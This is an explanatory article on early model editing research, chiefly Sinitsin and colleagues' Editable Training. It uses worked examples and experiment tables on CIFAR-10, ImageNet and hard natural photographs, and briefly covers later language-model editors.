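# Patching errors of trained neural networks, 2019 to 2021: from image classifiers to the first language-model editors

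## Why is it hard to correct a single mistake of a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on many examples. Model editing means changing a trained network so that it gives the right output on some chosen input or fact and otherwise behaves as before. Each such change is an *edit*, and an *editor* is the procedure that takes the model and the requested correction and returns the changed model. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) credit Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, at the Russian company Yandex and the Higher School of Economics, with first stating the problem in *Editable Neural Networks* (2020).

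Suppose a company runs an image classifier, a network that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, and a user reports a bird that the classifier labels "plane". A single mistake is often harmless, but it can do serious damage. Sinitsin and colleagues mention a mistake about a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, and a press report of an arrest after Facebook's translation turned "good morning" into "attack them". The company wants to correct the bird's label soon without changing the classifier's other answers.

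### The usual remedies

The company can add the correctly labelled bird to its training data and retrain the network from scratch, but for a large model that can take weeks. With a language model, someone also has to find and rewrite every passage that states the old fact before retraining, as Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. Retraining also does not guarantee the fix, because the corrected item is one among a great many, and the model should get it right about as often as any other. When Zhu and colleagues trained BERT-Base, a Google language model with 110 million weights, on the updated data with ordinary random sampling, it got only about 50% of the changed facts right, roughly its accuracy on all facts beforehand.

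A lookup table of exceptions takes far less computation. The system checks each incoming photograph against a list of known errors and, if it finds a match, returns the stored label instead of the network's output. This always corrects the reported photograph and leaves all other outputs unchanged, but it fails if the input changes even slightly. A picture of the same bird from another angle is not on the list, and neither is a reworded version of a question that the company has already corrected.

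The remaining option is to train the network further on the bird alone. This is quick and changes the network itself, but it causes trouble because of what a training step does.

### One gradient step, worked by hand

During training, a *loss* measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. As *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the gradient for any one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, so the weights do not adjust independently. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure started from an already trained network, usually on a small new dataset, which here is a single photograph.

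Take a network with just two weights, $(1, -1)$. It multiplies each of its two input numbers by the matching weight and adds the results, and a positive score means "yes". The input $(1, 2)$ scores $1 - 2 = -1$, a "no", but the right answer is "yes". For a score of this kind, the direction that raises it fastest is the input itself. So a gradient step adds some multiple of the input to the weights, say half of it:

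$$(1, -1) + 0.5 \cdot (1, 2) = (1.5,\ 0)$$

| Input | Right answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | −1 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1.5) | no | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, −1) | yes | 3 | 3 |

The step corrects the mistake but causes a new one on a nearby input. The input $(1, 1.5)$, correctly a "no" before the step, is now a confident "yes". This happens because the step changes the score of any other input by half of that input's dot product with the edited input (multiply matching entries, then add). The dot product is 4 for $(1, 1.5)$, so its score rises by 2, but it is 0 for $(2, -1)$, so that input's score does not change.

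A smaller step does not help. Adding $\eta$ times the input raises the score of $(1, 2)$ by $5\eta$ and that of its neighbour $(1, 1.5)$ by $4\eta$. The repair needs $\eta > 0.2$, but the neighbour flips once $\eta$ passes 0.125. No pair of weights classifies all three inputs correctly. The first two rows require a positive second weight, and the third row then requires a positive first weight. With both weights positive, $(1, 1.5)$ is wrongly classified as "yes".

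Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that many different settings of the weights give the same performance, so a network with more weights than it needs probably has a setting that does something new and lies close to the old one. But a gradient step on one example contains no information about any other input, so nothing steers it towards such a setting.

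The neighbour effect does show up in real networks. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a demonstration on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: after a single update on an image of a "4", the predictions for a "9", which looks similar, shifted more than those for a "0", which barely moved. (The demonstration used a large step to make the difference visible.)

The damage can also spread far beyond neighbours. Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts in BERT-Base by fine-tuning one layer on those facts alone, with no limit on how far the weights could move. Before the change, the model's accuracy on all the facts was 50.50%. Afterwards it gave the new answer for 77.5% to 82.5% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to 0.37% when they tuned the first layer, 15.09% for a middle layer and 1.12% for the last. Because this experiment made 32 corrections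 in a language model, its figures don't measure how much damage correcting a single bird would do in an image classifier. They do show that an edit can make most of the intended corrections while destroying almost all of the model's accuracy on other facts, and that the result depends on which weights the editor changes. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) finds that in image classifiers, too, the same kind of correction gives very different results in different layers.

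Researchers now dispute how much of the difficulty comes from fine-tuning itself. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, which introduced the language-model editor MEND, wrote that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. The model fits that example too closely and does worse on unrelated inputs and on rewordings of the corrected one. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attributed the poor results to the way editing researchers had used fine-tuning. The usual pipeline trains on one correction until the model has fully absorbed it, then moves to the next, which overdoes each edit and lets later edits interfere with earlier ones. Fine-tuning became substantially more effective when they returned to the ordinary practice of cycling through all the corrections in small batches. This seems to help most when there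 are many corrections to mix, since someone correcting a single misclassified photograph has no other corrections to batch with it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, is a wider problem that long predates model editing. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 with a small network that learned the sums with a one in them (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and the same sums reversed) and then trained on the sums with a two. After even one round on the twos, it could no longer answer the earlier sums properly.

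Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed *elastic weight consolidation* to reduce forgetting. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value, and penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the old task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication under the same title, confirmed that networks trained this way forget significantly less than those trained without the penalty, but learn the new task slightly less well.

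Editing is similar to the problem of forgetting, but research on forgetting usually deals with a sequence of whole tasks, whereas Sinitsin and colleagues wanted to make one correction within a task the network already performs. Zhu and colleagues add that a changed fact contradicts something the network learned earlier. A method that protects all old knowledge would therefore also protect the mistake.

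### What an editor has to achieve

Sinitsin and colleagues write the network as $f(x, \theta)$, with $x$ for the input and $\theta$ for all the weights. The editor is a function that returns new weights:

$$\hat\theta = Edit(\theta, l_e)$$

Here $l_e$ expresses the requested correction as a condition, $l_e(\hat\theta) \le 0$. For a classifier, $l_e$ is the log-probability of the model's top class minus the log-probability of the desired class, so it reaches zero exactly when the desired class is the top class. In the bird example, the condition holds once the model ranks "bird" above "plane" and every other label. The editor should then meet three requirements.

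- *Reliability*: the edited model gives the requested output on the input that was wrong.
- *Locality*: the edit leaves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged.
- *Efficiency*: the edit takes little time and memory.

Researchers tend to neglect the efficiency of editing, according to Mazzia and colleagues, even though it is a main reason to edit a network rather than retrain it on corrected data.

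Locality needs a measure. One option is to take a control set of other inputs and count how many predicted labels change. A count misses shifts that stop short of changing the label, and since it moves in jumps it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. For training, Sinitsin and colleagues therefore use the *KL divergence*, a number that says how far one probability distribution is from another, and which is zero when they are identical:

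$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

Say the classifier gave some unrelated photograph the probabilities $(0.9, 0.1)$ for "bird" and "plane", and after an edit it gives $(0.8, 0.2)$. Then the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037$$

The label is still "bird", so the count stays the same, but the divergence rises slightly. If the edit had pushed the probabilities to $(0.4, 0.6)$, the label would have flipped and the divergence would be about 0.55. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first case gives about 0.044. Sinitsin and colleagues put the original model's distribution first, and later editors such as MEND kept that order.

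The three requirements are incomplete, because the lookup table meets all of them. It always returns the right label for the listed photograph, changes nothing else, and needs very little computation. But it lacks *generalisation*, which means that the correction should also hold for inputs with the same meaning, such as another view of the bird or a paraphrase of a question. Sinitsin and colleagues criticised the lookup table for this and ran a small test of generalisation on pairs of similar images, but did not make it a requirement.

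Mitchell and colleagues made it a separate requirement that a correction carry over to rephrasings of the same question. Their example is a model that names Theresa May as the UK's prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. Correcting its answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should also correct its answer to "Who is the UK PM?", but should not affect its answer to a question about which team Messi plays for. Papers use different names for carrying over to rephrasings, which can mislead anyone who compares them. Mitchell and colleagues call it "generality". De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, call it "consistency" and use "generality" for the ability to edit a model that nobody trained with editing in mind.

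Generalisation and locality conflict, since an editor has to decide how far a correction should reach. In the two-weight network, the step also affected the input $(1, 1.5)$, which would have been welcome if that input had been another view of the same object. Current systems face the same conflict. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), on models that take both images and text, finds that success on the edited input does not guarantee generalisation, and that methods consistently trade generalisation against locality. Both properties matter in medicine. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) requires a corrected reading of one patient's scan to carry over to other patients with the same finding, and measures locality by how many previously correct answers the edit breaks.

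### Three framings, 2020 to 2021

Early papers differed on what counts as a mistake. *Editable Neural Networks* (ICLR 2020) treats it as one wrong example, and its method, Editable Training, prepares the network for corrections during training. Much of the work on classifiers has kept this framing. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes existing methods as computationally intensive and mostly limited to correcting misclassified images one at a time.

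In August 2020, Goel, Gu and colleagues addressed classifiers that fail on a whole *subgroup*, a part of a class that shares a feature irrelevant to the label, in *Model Patching*. Skin cancer classifiers trained on a public set of images did better on benign lesions with a visible bandage than on those without one, because they had learned to associate coloured bandages with the benign class. Model patching retrains the classifier on altered images to break that association. A recent task lies between correcting a single example and correcting a subgroup. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a language model edits a classifier's weights directly to stop it from confusing one class with another. The edit is scored on both the images it repairs and the correct predictions it preserves.

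Zhu and colleagues followed in December 2020 with work on correcting outdated facts. If a model has stored "Eliud Kipchoge" as the holder of the marathon world record and another runner breaks it, that answer has to change while the model's other answers stay the same. They fine-tuned the model while limiting how much its weights could change, and tested this method only on BERT and two related language models. De Cao and colleagues in April 2021 and Mitchell and colleagues in October 2021 then built editors for the same kind of correction.

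## How can a network be trained so that its mistakes are easy to correct?

In the two-weight network, the gradient step that corrected the output for one input made the output for its neighbour wrong, whatever the step size. Sinitsin and colleagues, whose abstract was online by October 2019, keep the gradient step but prepare the network for it with a method called Editable Training. The method makes practice edits throughout training and adjusts the weights so that these edits succeed within a few steps and disturb other predictions as little as possible. After training, an ordinary gradient-based editor should be able to correct real mistakes with less damage to other predictions.

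### When an edit is finished

Practice edits and real edits stop at the same point, when the constraint $l_e(\hat\theta) \le 0$ holds. Written out for an image $x$ and a wanted label $y_{ref}$, the gap $l_e$ is:

$$l_e(\hat\theta) = \max_{y_i} \log p(y_i \mid x, \hat\theta) - \log p(y_{ref} \mid x, \hat\theta)$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes labels a bird "plane", and an editor needs two steps to correct it (the numbers are invented):

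| | Plane | Bird | Ship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | ln 0.60 − ln 0.30 = 0.693 |
| After one step | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | ln 0.50 − ln 0.40 = 0.223 |
| After two steps | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 | ln 0.49 − ln 0.49 = 0 |

The gap can't fall below zero, because the wanted class is one of the classes that the maximum runs over. So editing stops as soon as "bird" becomes the most probable class, even though the model still gives "plane" a probability of 0.41. This keeps the edit small but leaves a thin margin, so the model might well classify a slightly different photograph of the same bird as "plane" again. A recent method in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* uses a wider margin. It sizes each practice edit so that the wanted class's raw score is, on average, one unit above the old class's, which makes the wanted class about 2.7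 times as probable.

The same constraint works outside image classification. A translation model has too many possible outputs to compare them all, so Sinitsin and colleagues compare the desired translation with 32 likely alternatives from an ordinarily trained model.

### The gradient-descent editor

The basic editor checks the constraint and, if it is not met, takes a gradient step on $l_e$. It repeats this for at most $k$ steps.

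$$Edit^k_\alpha(\theta, l_e) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } l_e(\theta) \le 0 \text{ or } k = 0 \\ Edit^{k-1}_\alpha(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta l_e(\theta),\ l_e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the wanted class still doesn't have the highest score after the maximum number of steps, the edit has failed and the editor returns the latest weights. Because this editor doesn't guarantee reliability, the experiments report a success rate.

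There are many ways to turn a gradient into a step, and the choice matters a lot even for a network that has not been trained to be easy to edit. Sinitsin and colleagues tested six on a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 6.3% of the test images. They made 1,000 edits, each starting from the original weights and intended to make the network give one test image a random label. They measured the *drawdown*, the average change in test error per edit.

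Most of these "corrections" therefore asked for a wrong label. This is a reasonable test of whether an editor can change a prediction to any label the user chooses. But because the random label was drawn from all ten classes, about one edit in ten must have asked for the label the model already gave. The editor returns the model unchanged in these cases, and the averages count them as successes.

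| Editor | How it turns the gradient into a step | Drawdown | Success within 10 steps | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | multiplies it by a fixed step size | 3.8% | 98.8% | 3.54 |
| Scaled gradient descent | also divides by the length of the first gradient | 2.81% | 99.1% | 3.91 |
| RProp | uses only the sign for each weight | 1.99% | 100% | 2.99 |
| RMSProp | divides by each weight's recent gradient size | 1.77% | 100% | 3.11 |
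| Momentum | adds a share of the earlier steps | 2.42% | 96.0% | 5.60 |
| Adam | combines momentum with scaling for each weight | 19.4% | 100% | 3.86 |

Drawdown is in percentage points. On the 10,000 test images, edits changed the number of errors by an average of 380 with plain gradient descent, 177 with RMSProp and 1,940 with Adam.

RMSProp and RProp give similar results because their first steps are the same and a typical edit takes only about three steps, too few for them to diverge much. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, which starts at the size of the first gradient. The first step therefore keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every weight by the same amount, as RProp does. Plain gradient descent moves weights with large gradients much further than the rest. The paper reports that evening out the steps improved locality in its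 experiments, but it doesn't derive this result.

Momentum normally helps by producing larger updates in directions that recur over many steps. An edit takes only three to six steps, which Sinitsin and colleagues argue is too few for the momentum term to gather useful statistics. When they tuned Adam's momentum without restrictions, the tuning procedure set it to zero, which turns Adam into RMSProp. They then required a momentum setting of at least 0.1 to keep the two methods distinct.

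This explains why momentum adds little, but it doesn't explain Adam's 19.4%. The paper says Adam and momentum show "smaller gains" than RMSProp. That is true of momentum, but Adam does five times as much damage as plain gradient descent. With a momentum setting of 0.1, nine tenths of each step still comes from the current gradient, so one would expect a well-tuned Adam to perform similarly to RMSProp. Because the figure is hard to explain, it would be unwise to conclude from it that Adam is always bad for editing.

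The table's results also depend on which part of the network each editor changes. The researchers let each editor change either the whole network or one of its four middle blocks, which they call chains, and reported the choice with the smallest drawdown. Plain gradient descent did best on the whole network and RMSProp on the third chain alone. When both edit the whole network, the gap narrows to 3.8% for gradient descent against 2.29% for RMSProp. When both edit the third chain, it widens to 5.3% against 1.77%. On the first chain, RMSProp does worse than gradient descent, at 22.8% against 18.3%. So a good editor for an ordinary network needs a step rule that suits the part of the network it changes.

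### Training through the editor

A better editor roughly halves the damage but does not change how the network was trained. Training the network differently could also reduce the damage. In the two-weight example, an edit changed another input's score in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, which are fixed. A deeper network first turns each input into *features*, the numbers that its earlier layers compute, and its last layer turns those into scores. If the editor changes the last layer, the side effect depends on the dot product of the two inputs' features, which training can change.

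A linear first layer in front of the two weights can turn the edited input $(1, 2)$ into $(1, 0)$ and its neighbour $(1, 1.5)$ into $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is then 0, so the edit no longer affects the neighbour. But the same layer turns the third input, $(2, -1)$, into $(-8, 10)$, and its dot product with the edited input goes from 0 to −8. The edit now affects the third input instead, because two features are too few to keep three inputs apart. A network with more features and nonlinear layers can separate inputs better.

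Finding such features by hand is hopeless in a real network, so Editable Training uses *meta-learning*, which trains a model to learn well later. The approach comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (MAML), by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017). They wanted a network that could learn a new task, such as recognising a new kind of object, from a handful of examples. In their words, the method trains the model to be "easy to fine-tune".

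MAML has an inner and an outer update. The inner update takes a trial gradient step on a new task's loss $\mathcal{L}$, from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The outer update measures how well the model performs at $\theta'$ and then changes the *starting* weights $\theta$ so that the result of the trial step improves. This requires knowing how $\theta'$ moves when $\theta$ moves. For a single weight, the chain rule gives

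$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta} = 1 - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}''(\theta)$$

If $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (\theta - 3)^2$, $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gradient is −4, so the trial step gives $\theta' = 1.4$. The second derivative is 2, so $d\theta'/d\theta = 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, and raising the starting weight by 0.01 raises the result by 0.008. Finn and colleagues call differentiating through the trial step in this way taking a gradient through a gradient.

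The gradient-descent editor is a chain of such steps, so the same calculus applies to it. MAML optimizes for weights from which a small change greatly improves performance on a new task. Editable Training also requires that change to have almost no effect on any other input.

### The three-part objective

Sinitsin and colleagues combine these demands in a single loss, which training minimises:

$$\text{total loss} = \mathcal{L}_{base} + c_{edit}\, \mathcal{L}_{edit} + c_{loc}\, \mathcal{L}_{loc}$$

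$$\mathcal{L}_{edit} = \max(0,\ l_e(\hat\theta)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{loc} = \mathop{E}_{x \sim p(x)} D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, \theta)\ \|\ p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)\big)$$

where $\hat\theta = Edit^k_\alpha(\theta, l_e)$ are the weights after the practice edit.

- $\mathcal{L}_{base}$ is the ordinary task loss of the unedited network, such as its error in classifying photographs.
- $\mathcal{L}_{edit}$ is whatever gap remains after $k$ steps. It is zero if the practice edit succeeded.
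- $\mathcal{L}_{loc}$ is the average KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, over ordinary inputs.

Raising $c_{edit}$ gives more priority to edits that finish within the budget, and raising $c_{loc}$ gives more priority to edits without side effects. Both terms compete with the task loss for the same weights. The edit and locality terms also constrain each other. Training adjusts the editor's step size along with the network, so without the edit term it could satisfy the locality term by shrinking the steps until edits changed nothing.

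On CIFAR-10, one training batch goes like this:

1. Compute the task loss on a batch of labelled photographs with the current weights $\theta$.
2. Pick one training image and give it a random label from the ten classes. This pair defines the constraint $l_e$.
3. Run the editor from $\theta$ for up to ten steps, which gives the temporary weights $\hat\theta$.
4. Compute the gap $l_e$ that remains at $\hat\theta$.
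5. Compare the predictions of $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ on ordinary images and average the KL divergence.
6. Add up the three terms, follow the gradient back through the editor's steps to $\theta$ and to the step size, and update both. Throw $\hat\theta$ away.

Step 6 discards the edited weights, so the random labels don't teach the network wrong answers. They only train it to be easier to edit. If the task loss is 0.20, the practice edit succeeds and the average divergence is 0.037, then with $c_{loc} = 0.01$ the objective is $0.20 + 0 + 0.01 \cdot 0.037 = 0.20037$. The locality term is a tiny part of the total, but it still affects training over many batches.

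The objective does not reward generalisation, because the edit term is computed only on the edited photograph. If another view of the same bird is among the ordinary images, the locality term even discourages changing its old label. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* fixes this by defining each practice edit with a few images of a concept and then checking the result on other images of that concept.

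Later editors for language models continued to combine an edit loss with a locality loss. *EMSEdit* (2025) describes a family of editors that use the two losses to train a separate network to produce the weight changes, so the language model itself needs no preparation. *MetaKE* (2026) still measures locality by the KL divergence from the model before the edit to the model after it.

### What preparation costs

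Each editor step in a practice edit needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training then backpropagates through all of those steps, which requires second derivatives and keeping the intermediate results in memory. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that reduced computation by leaving out the second derivatives. Sinitsin and colleagues saved time by letting the editor change only the third chain, which worked almost as well as editing the whole network. Even with that saving, Editable Training on CIFAR-10 took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

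The owner has to do this extra training before anyone has found a mistake, even if none ever turns up. An existing network can be fine-tuned instead of trained from scratch. The task loss is then the KL divergence from the original network's predictions, which keeps the prepared copy's behavior close to the original's. For two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, this preparation took under 48 hours on one consumer graphics card, and each edit afterwards took less than 150 milliseconds. The preparation is worthwhile for a company that expects a steady flow of corrections to one model, but not for somebody with a single error to fix.

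Mitchell and colleagues raised further objections when they compared Editable Training with their own editor for language models. Preparation changes the model's weights, so the prepared model may not give the same predictions as the original. Keeping the two close during training requires an extra copy of the original in memory, which is difficult when one copy already fills much of a graphics card. Preparation must also be repeated for each new model, whereas a separate editor could in theory learn to serve several.

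### Is editability nearly free?

This training could also make the network worse at its ordinary task, but Sinitsin and colleagues argue that it need not. They report that with sufficiently small coefficients, none of their experiments showed a deterioration on the main task, and edits still improved. They explain that neural networks typically have more weights than their task requires, which leaves room, lacking in the two-feature example, to arrange the features for editing as well.

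Their CIFAR-10 runs can test the argument because they include one network trained with a locality coefficient ten times as large. In all three rows below, RMSProp edits the third chain. The last column adds the first two, as a rough estimate of the error after one edit.

| Training | Test error before editing | Drawdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.30% | 1.77% | 8.07% |
| Editable, $c_{loc} = 0.01$ | 6.31% | 0.86% | 7.17% |
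| Editable, $c_{loc} = 0.1$ | 7.19% | 0.65% | 7.84% |

The results with the small coefficient support the claim, since it halves the drawdown and raises the test error by only 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. The large coefficient lowers the drawdown by only another 0.21 points and raises the test error by 0.88. The network trained with it makes about as many errors before any edit as the small-coefficient network makes after one. If the damage from successive edits added up, which it may not, the large-coefficient network would start to make fewer errors than the other at the fifth edit.

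The network does have spare capacity, then, but it runs out somewhere between the two settings. This is consistent with the paper, which warns that large coefficients sacrifice performance and makes its claim only for "sufficiently small" ones. An owner has to find the right value by trial, and it doesn't carry over between tasks. On German-to-English translation, a coefficient of 100 did not reduce quality. The prepared model scored 34.80 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, against 34.77 for ordinary training, and the average loss of BLEU per edit fell from 0.76 to 0.35.

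The evidence that networks can be made editable with little loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for why. Spare capacity could explain these results, but a more direct test would be to train networks of several sizes with the same coefficients and see whether the smaller ones lose more accuracy.

### A retest in 2026

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* also tested whether Editable Training helps its language-model editors, which change weights without gradients. The researchers prepared networks with a version of Editable Training whose practice edits change only the final layer, in one or five gradient steps. They scored each edit by the share of intended changes it made minus the share of other predictions it disturbed.

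Across nine combinations of dataset, task and network, the average score with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as editor was 0.71 for networks with Editable Training and 0.63 for ordinary ones. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the averages were 0.68 and 0.60. Editable Training prepares a network for gradient steps, but it also helped these editors, which don't use them. The weight changes that Opus wrote by hand resembled a gradient step fairly closely in most settings, which helps explain the benefit. Editable Training mainly made smaller changes sufficient. On one bird dataset, Opus's typical change to an ordinary network was almost five times as large as its change to one with Editable Training.

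Results varied widely around these averages. When Astra had to stop a classifier from confusing two groups of objects in Entity-30, a subset of ImageNet, Editable Training raised the score from 0.46 to 0.81. It helped little when ordinary networks were already easy to edit, and in one such case it lowered Opus's score from 0.81 to 0.65. Two weaker language models did not reliably benefit from any kind of preparation. The researchers suggest first making a few edits on the ordinary network to find out whether preparing one is worthwhile.

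They also propose Edit-Ready Training, a similar method that needs less computation. It keeps the three-part loss but replaces the editor's gradient steps with a single formula, so training no longer has to differentiate through a chain of steps. The formula subtracts the average features of images that should stay the same from the average features of the images to be changed, then uses the difference to shift the final layer's weights towards the new class and away from the old one. Edit-Ready Training scored slightly higher than Editable Training, at 0.74 with Astra and 0.72 with Opus, though neither lead was statistically significant. With every training method they tried, whether or not it prepared the network for editing, the edits still left the classifiers 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate on the full test sets.

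## How well did editable training work on images?

Editable Training halved the drawdown on CIFAR-10 but makes training take 2.5 times as long, so it is justified only if it works better than methods that can correct an ordinary network. Sinitsin and colleagues compared it with adding elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing weights that matter to the old task, to the editor. They used the same design as in their comparison of step rules, and in every case below the editor changes only the third chain.

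| Network | Drawdown with gradient descent | Drawdown with RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.3% | 1.77% |
| Ordinary, editor with elastic weight consolidation | 1.92% | 1.24% |
| Editable Training | 1.44% | 0.86% |

Editable Training does better in both columns, but the penalty alone achieves more than half of the improvement with RMSProp and nearly 90% of it with plain gradient descent. The penalty requires an estimate of how much each weight matters, but no new training. It makes the editor slightly less reliable: 1.9% of the RMSProp edits failed to reach the requested label within ten steps, while every edit to the network with Editable Training succeeded. The paper doesn't report a combination of the two methods, which would have shown whether they remove the same damage. Two other methods, which correct errors without changing the network's weights, had drawdowns of just over 1%.

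The choice of step rule matters here too. Plain gradient descent on a network trained with Editable Training (1.44%) does only a little better than RMSProp on an ordinary one (1.77%), so switching to RMSProp gives much of the benefit without the longer training. The paper gives one figure for each setting and no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

### Which images an edit disturbs

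In the two-weight network, the edit worsened the prediction for a nearby input but not for a more distant one. Sinitsin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ordinary ResNet-18 when they split the drawdown by class. Most of it came from images in the edited image's original class. For example, if an editor makes the network call one photograph of a plane a "truck", accuracy drops most on other photographs of planes.

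This may not hold in the same way when an edit corrects a real error. The network correctly classified 94% of the test images before editing, so in nearly all the edits, the image's predicted class was also its true class. When the network labels a bird "plane", the two classes differ. The damage would then presumably fall mainly on real planes, because the edit lowers the score for "plane" on inputs that look somewhat plane-like to the network, but the experiment can't confirm this.

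The researchers then looked at whether Editable Training changes the pattern. For each of 4,500 edits, they computed the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit on each of the 10,000 test images. These 10,000 numbers describe the edit's side effects. They plotted each edit as a point using t-SNE, which tries to keep edits with similar side effects close together. Edits to the ordinary network clustered by the original class of the edited image. With Editable Training, the clusters depended on both the original and the requested class, and many of them merged in the middle of the plot.

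Sinitsin and colleagues hypothesize that Editable Training teaches the network features that make an edit affect other images of the same class less. They report drawdown by class only for the ordinary network, and reporting it for the editable network too would have tested the hypothesis more directly. They also measured how many independent patterns of side effects account for most of the variation between edits, and took the result as evidence that Editable Training uses more of the network's capacity. This fits their explanation for why making a network editable lowers its accuracy so little, but it doesn't show that using more capacity reduces the damage from edits.

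### ImageNet and the effect of distillation

For ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues used Editable Training to fine-tune two publicly available classifiers, a ResNet-18 and the deeper DenseNet-169. They again made 1,000 edits to random labels, now with RMSProp, and measured drawdown on the 50,000 validation images. The editor changed either the existing third chain or an extra layer that the researchers inserted near the end of the network.

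Fine-tuning with Editable Training includes *distillation*, which means training one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. An ordinary label gives only the correct class, such as husky. Output probabilities, such as 70% husky, 20% wolf and almost 0% teapot, also show which classes resemble each other. Here the network learns from its own original version. The researchers noticed that distillation by itself lowered the test error, so they trained another set of networks with distillation but without the edit and locality terms.

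| Network | Part edited | Training before the edits | Test error | Drawdown | Change in errors per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | third chain | none | 30.95% | 3.89% | 1,945 |
| ResNet-18 | third chain | Editable Training | 30.53% | 3.78% | 1,890 |
| ResNet-18 | extra layer | none | 30.95% | 9.18% | 4,590 |
| ResNet-18 | extra layer | distillation alone | 30.75% | 2.80% | 1,400 |
| ResNet-18 | extra layer | Editable Training | 30.61% | 0.57% | 285 |
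| DenseNet-169 | third chain | none | 25.49% | 5.20% | 2,600 |
| DenseNet-169 | third chain | Editable Training | 24.32% | 4.47% | 2,235 |
| DenseNet-169 | extra layer | none | 25.47% | 9.05% | 4,525 |
| DenseNet-169 | extra layer | distillation alone | 24.33% | 1.67% | 835 |
| DenseNet-169 | extra layer | Editable Training | 24.38% | 0.96% | 480 |

With the extra layer, the drawdown of the ResNet-18 falls from 9.18% to 0.57%, a factor of 16. Distillation alone reduces it by a factor of 3.3, and the edit and locality terms reduce it by a further factor of 4.9. For the DenseNet-169, most of the reduction comes from distillation, which cuts the drawdown by a factor of 5.4. Editable Training reduces it only by a further factor of 1.7.

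Even the part of the improvement credited to distillation is hard to interpret. Without fine-tuning, the extra layer keeps its random initial weights, so the drop from 9.18% to 2.80% compares an untrained layer with a trained one. Any training of that layer might have helped, including training on ordinary labels, which the researchers didn't try. Someone editing a pre-trained ResNet-18 would not insert a random layer first, so the relevant baseline for them is the 3.89% from editing the third chain. Editable Training with an extra layer improves on that by a factor of about 7.

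Editing the third chain itself barely improved, from 3.89% to 3.78%, although the figure had halved for the same kind of chain on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't explain why, but one reason may be the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The researchers set it a hundred times lower for existing layers than for the extra one, whereas the CIFAR-10 network had learned to be editable from the start. The existing layers may therefore not have changed enough during fine-tuning to become easy to edit. In any case, the good ImageNet results depend on adding a new layer.

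### Realistic corrections

Most of the edits in these tests were unrealistic, since a user is far more likely to report that a "plane" is really a bird than a truck. Sinitsin and colleagues therefore turned to Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that are especially hard for neural networks to classify. A pre-trained model classifies fewer than 1% of them correctly, although the right class is usually among its 100 most probable ones. The researchers edited the ResNet-18 to give 1,000 of these photographs their true labels, one photograph at a time.

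They also changed the practice edits. In the version they call Match Ranks, these edits used ordinary ImageNet photographs but more realistic targets. The researchers recorded where the model ranked the right answers for the hard photographs, and drew the practice targets from similar ranks. A third version used 6,500 of the hard photographs for practice, none of them among the 1,000 test cases.

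| Training before the edits | Drawdown | Change in errors per edit, out of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54% | 2,270 |
| Distillation alone | 1.62% | 810 |
| Editable Training, random targets | 0.314% | 157 |
| Editable Training, practice on hard photographs | 0.167% | about 84 |
| Editable Training, Match Ranks | 0.146% | 73 |

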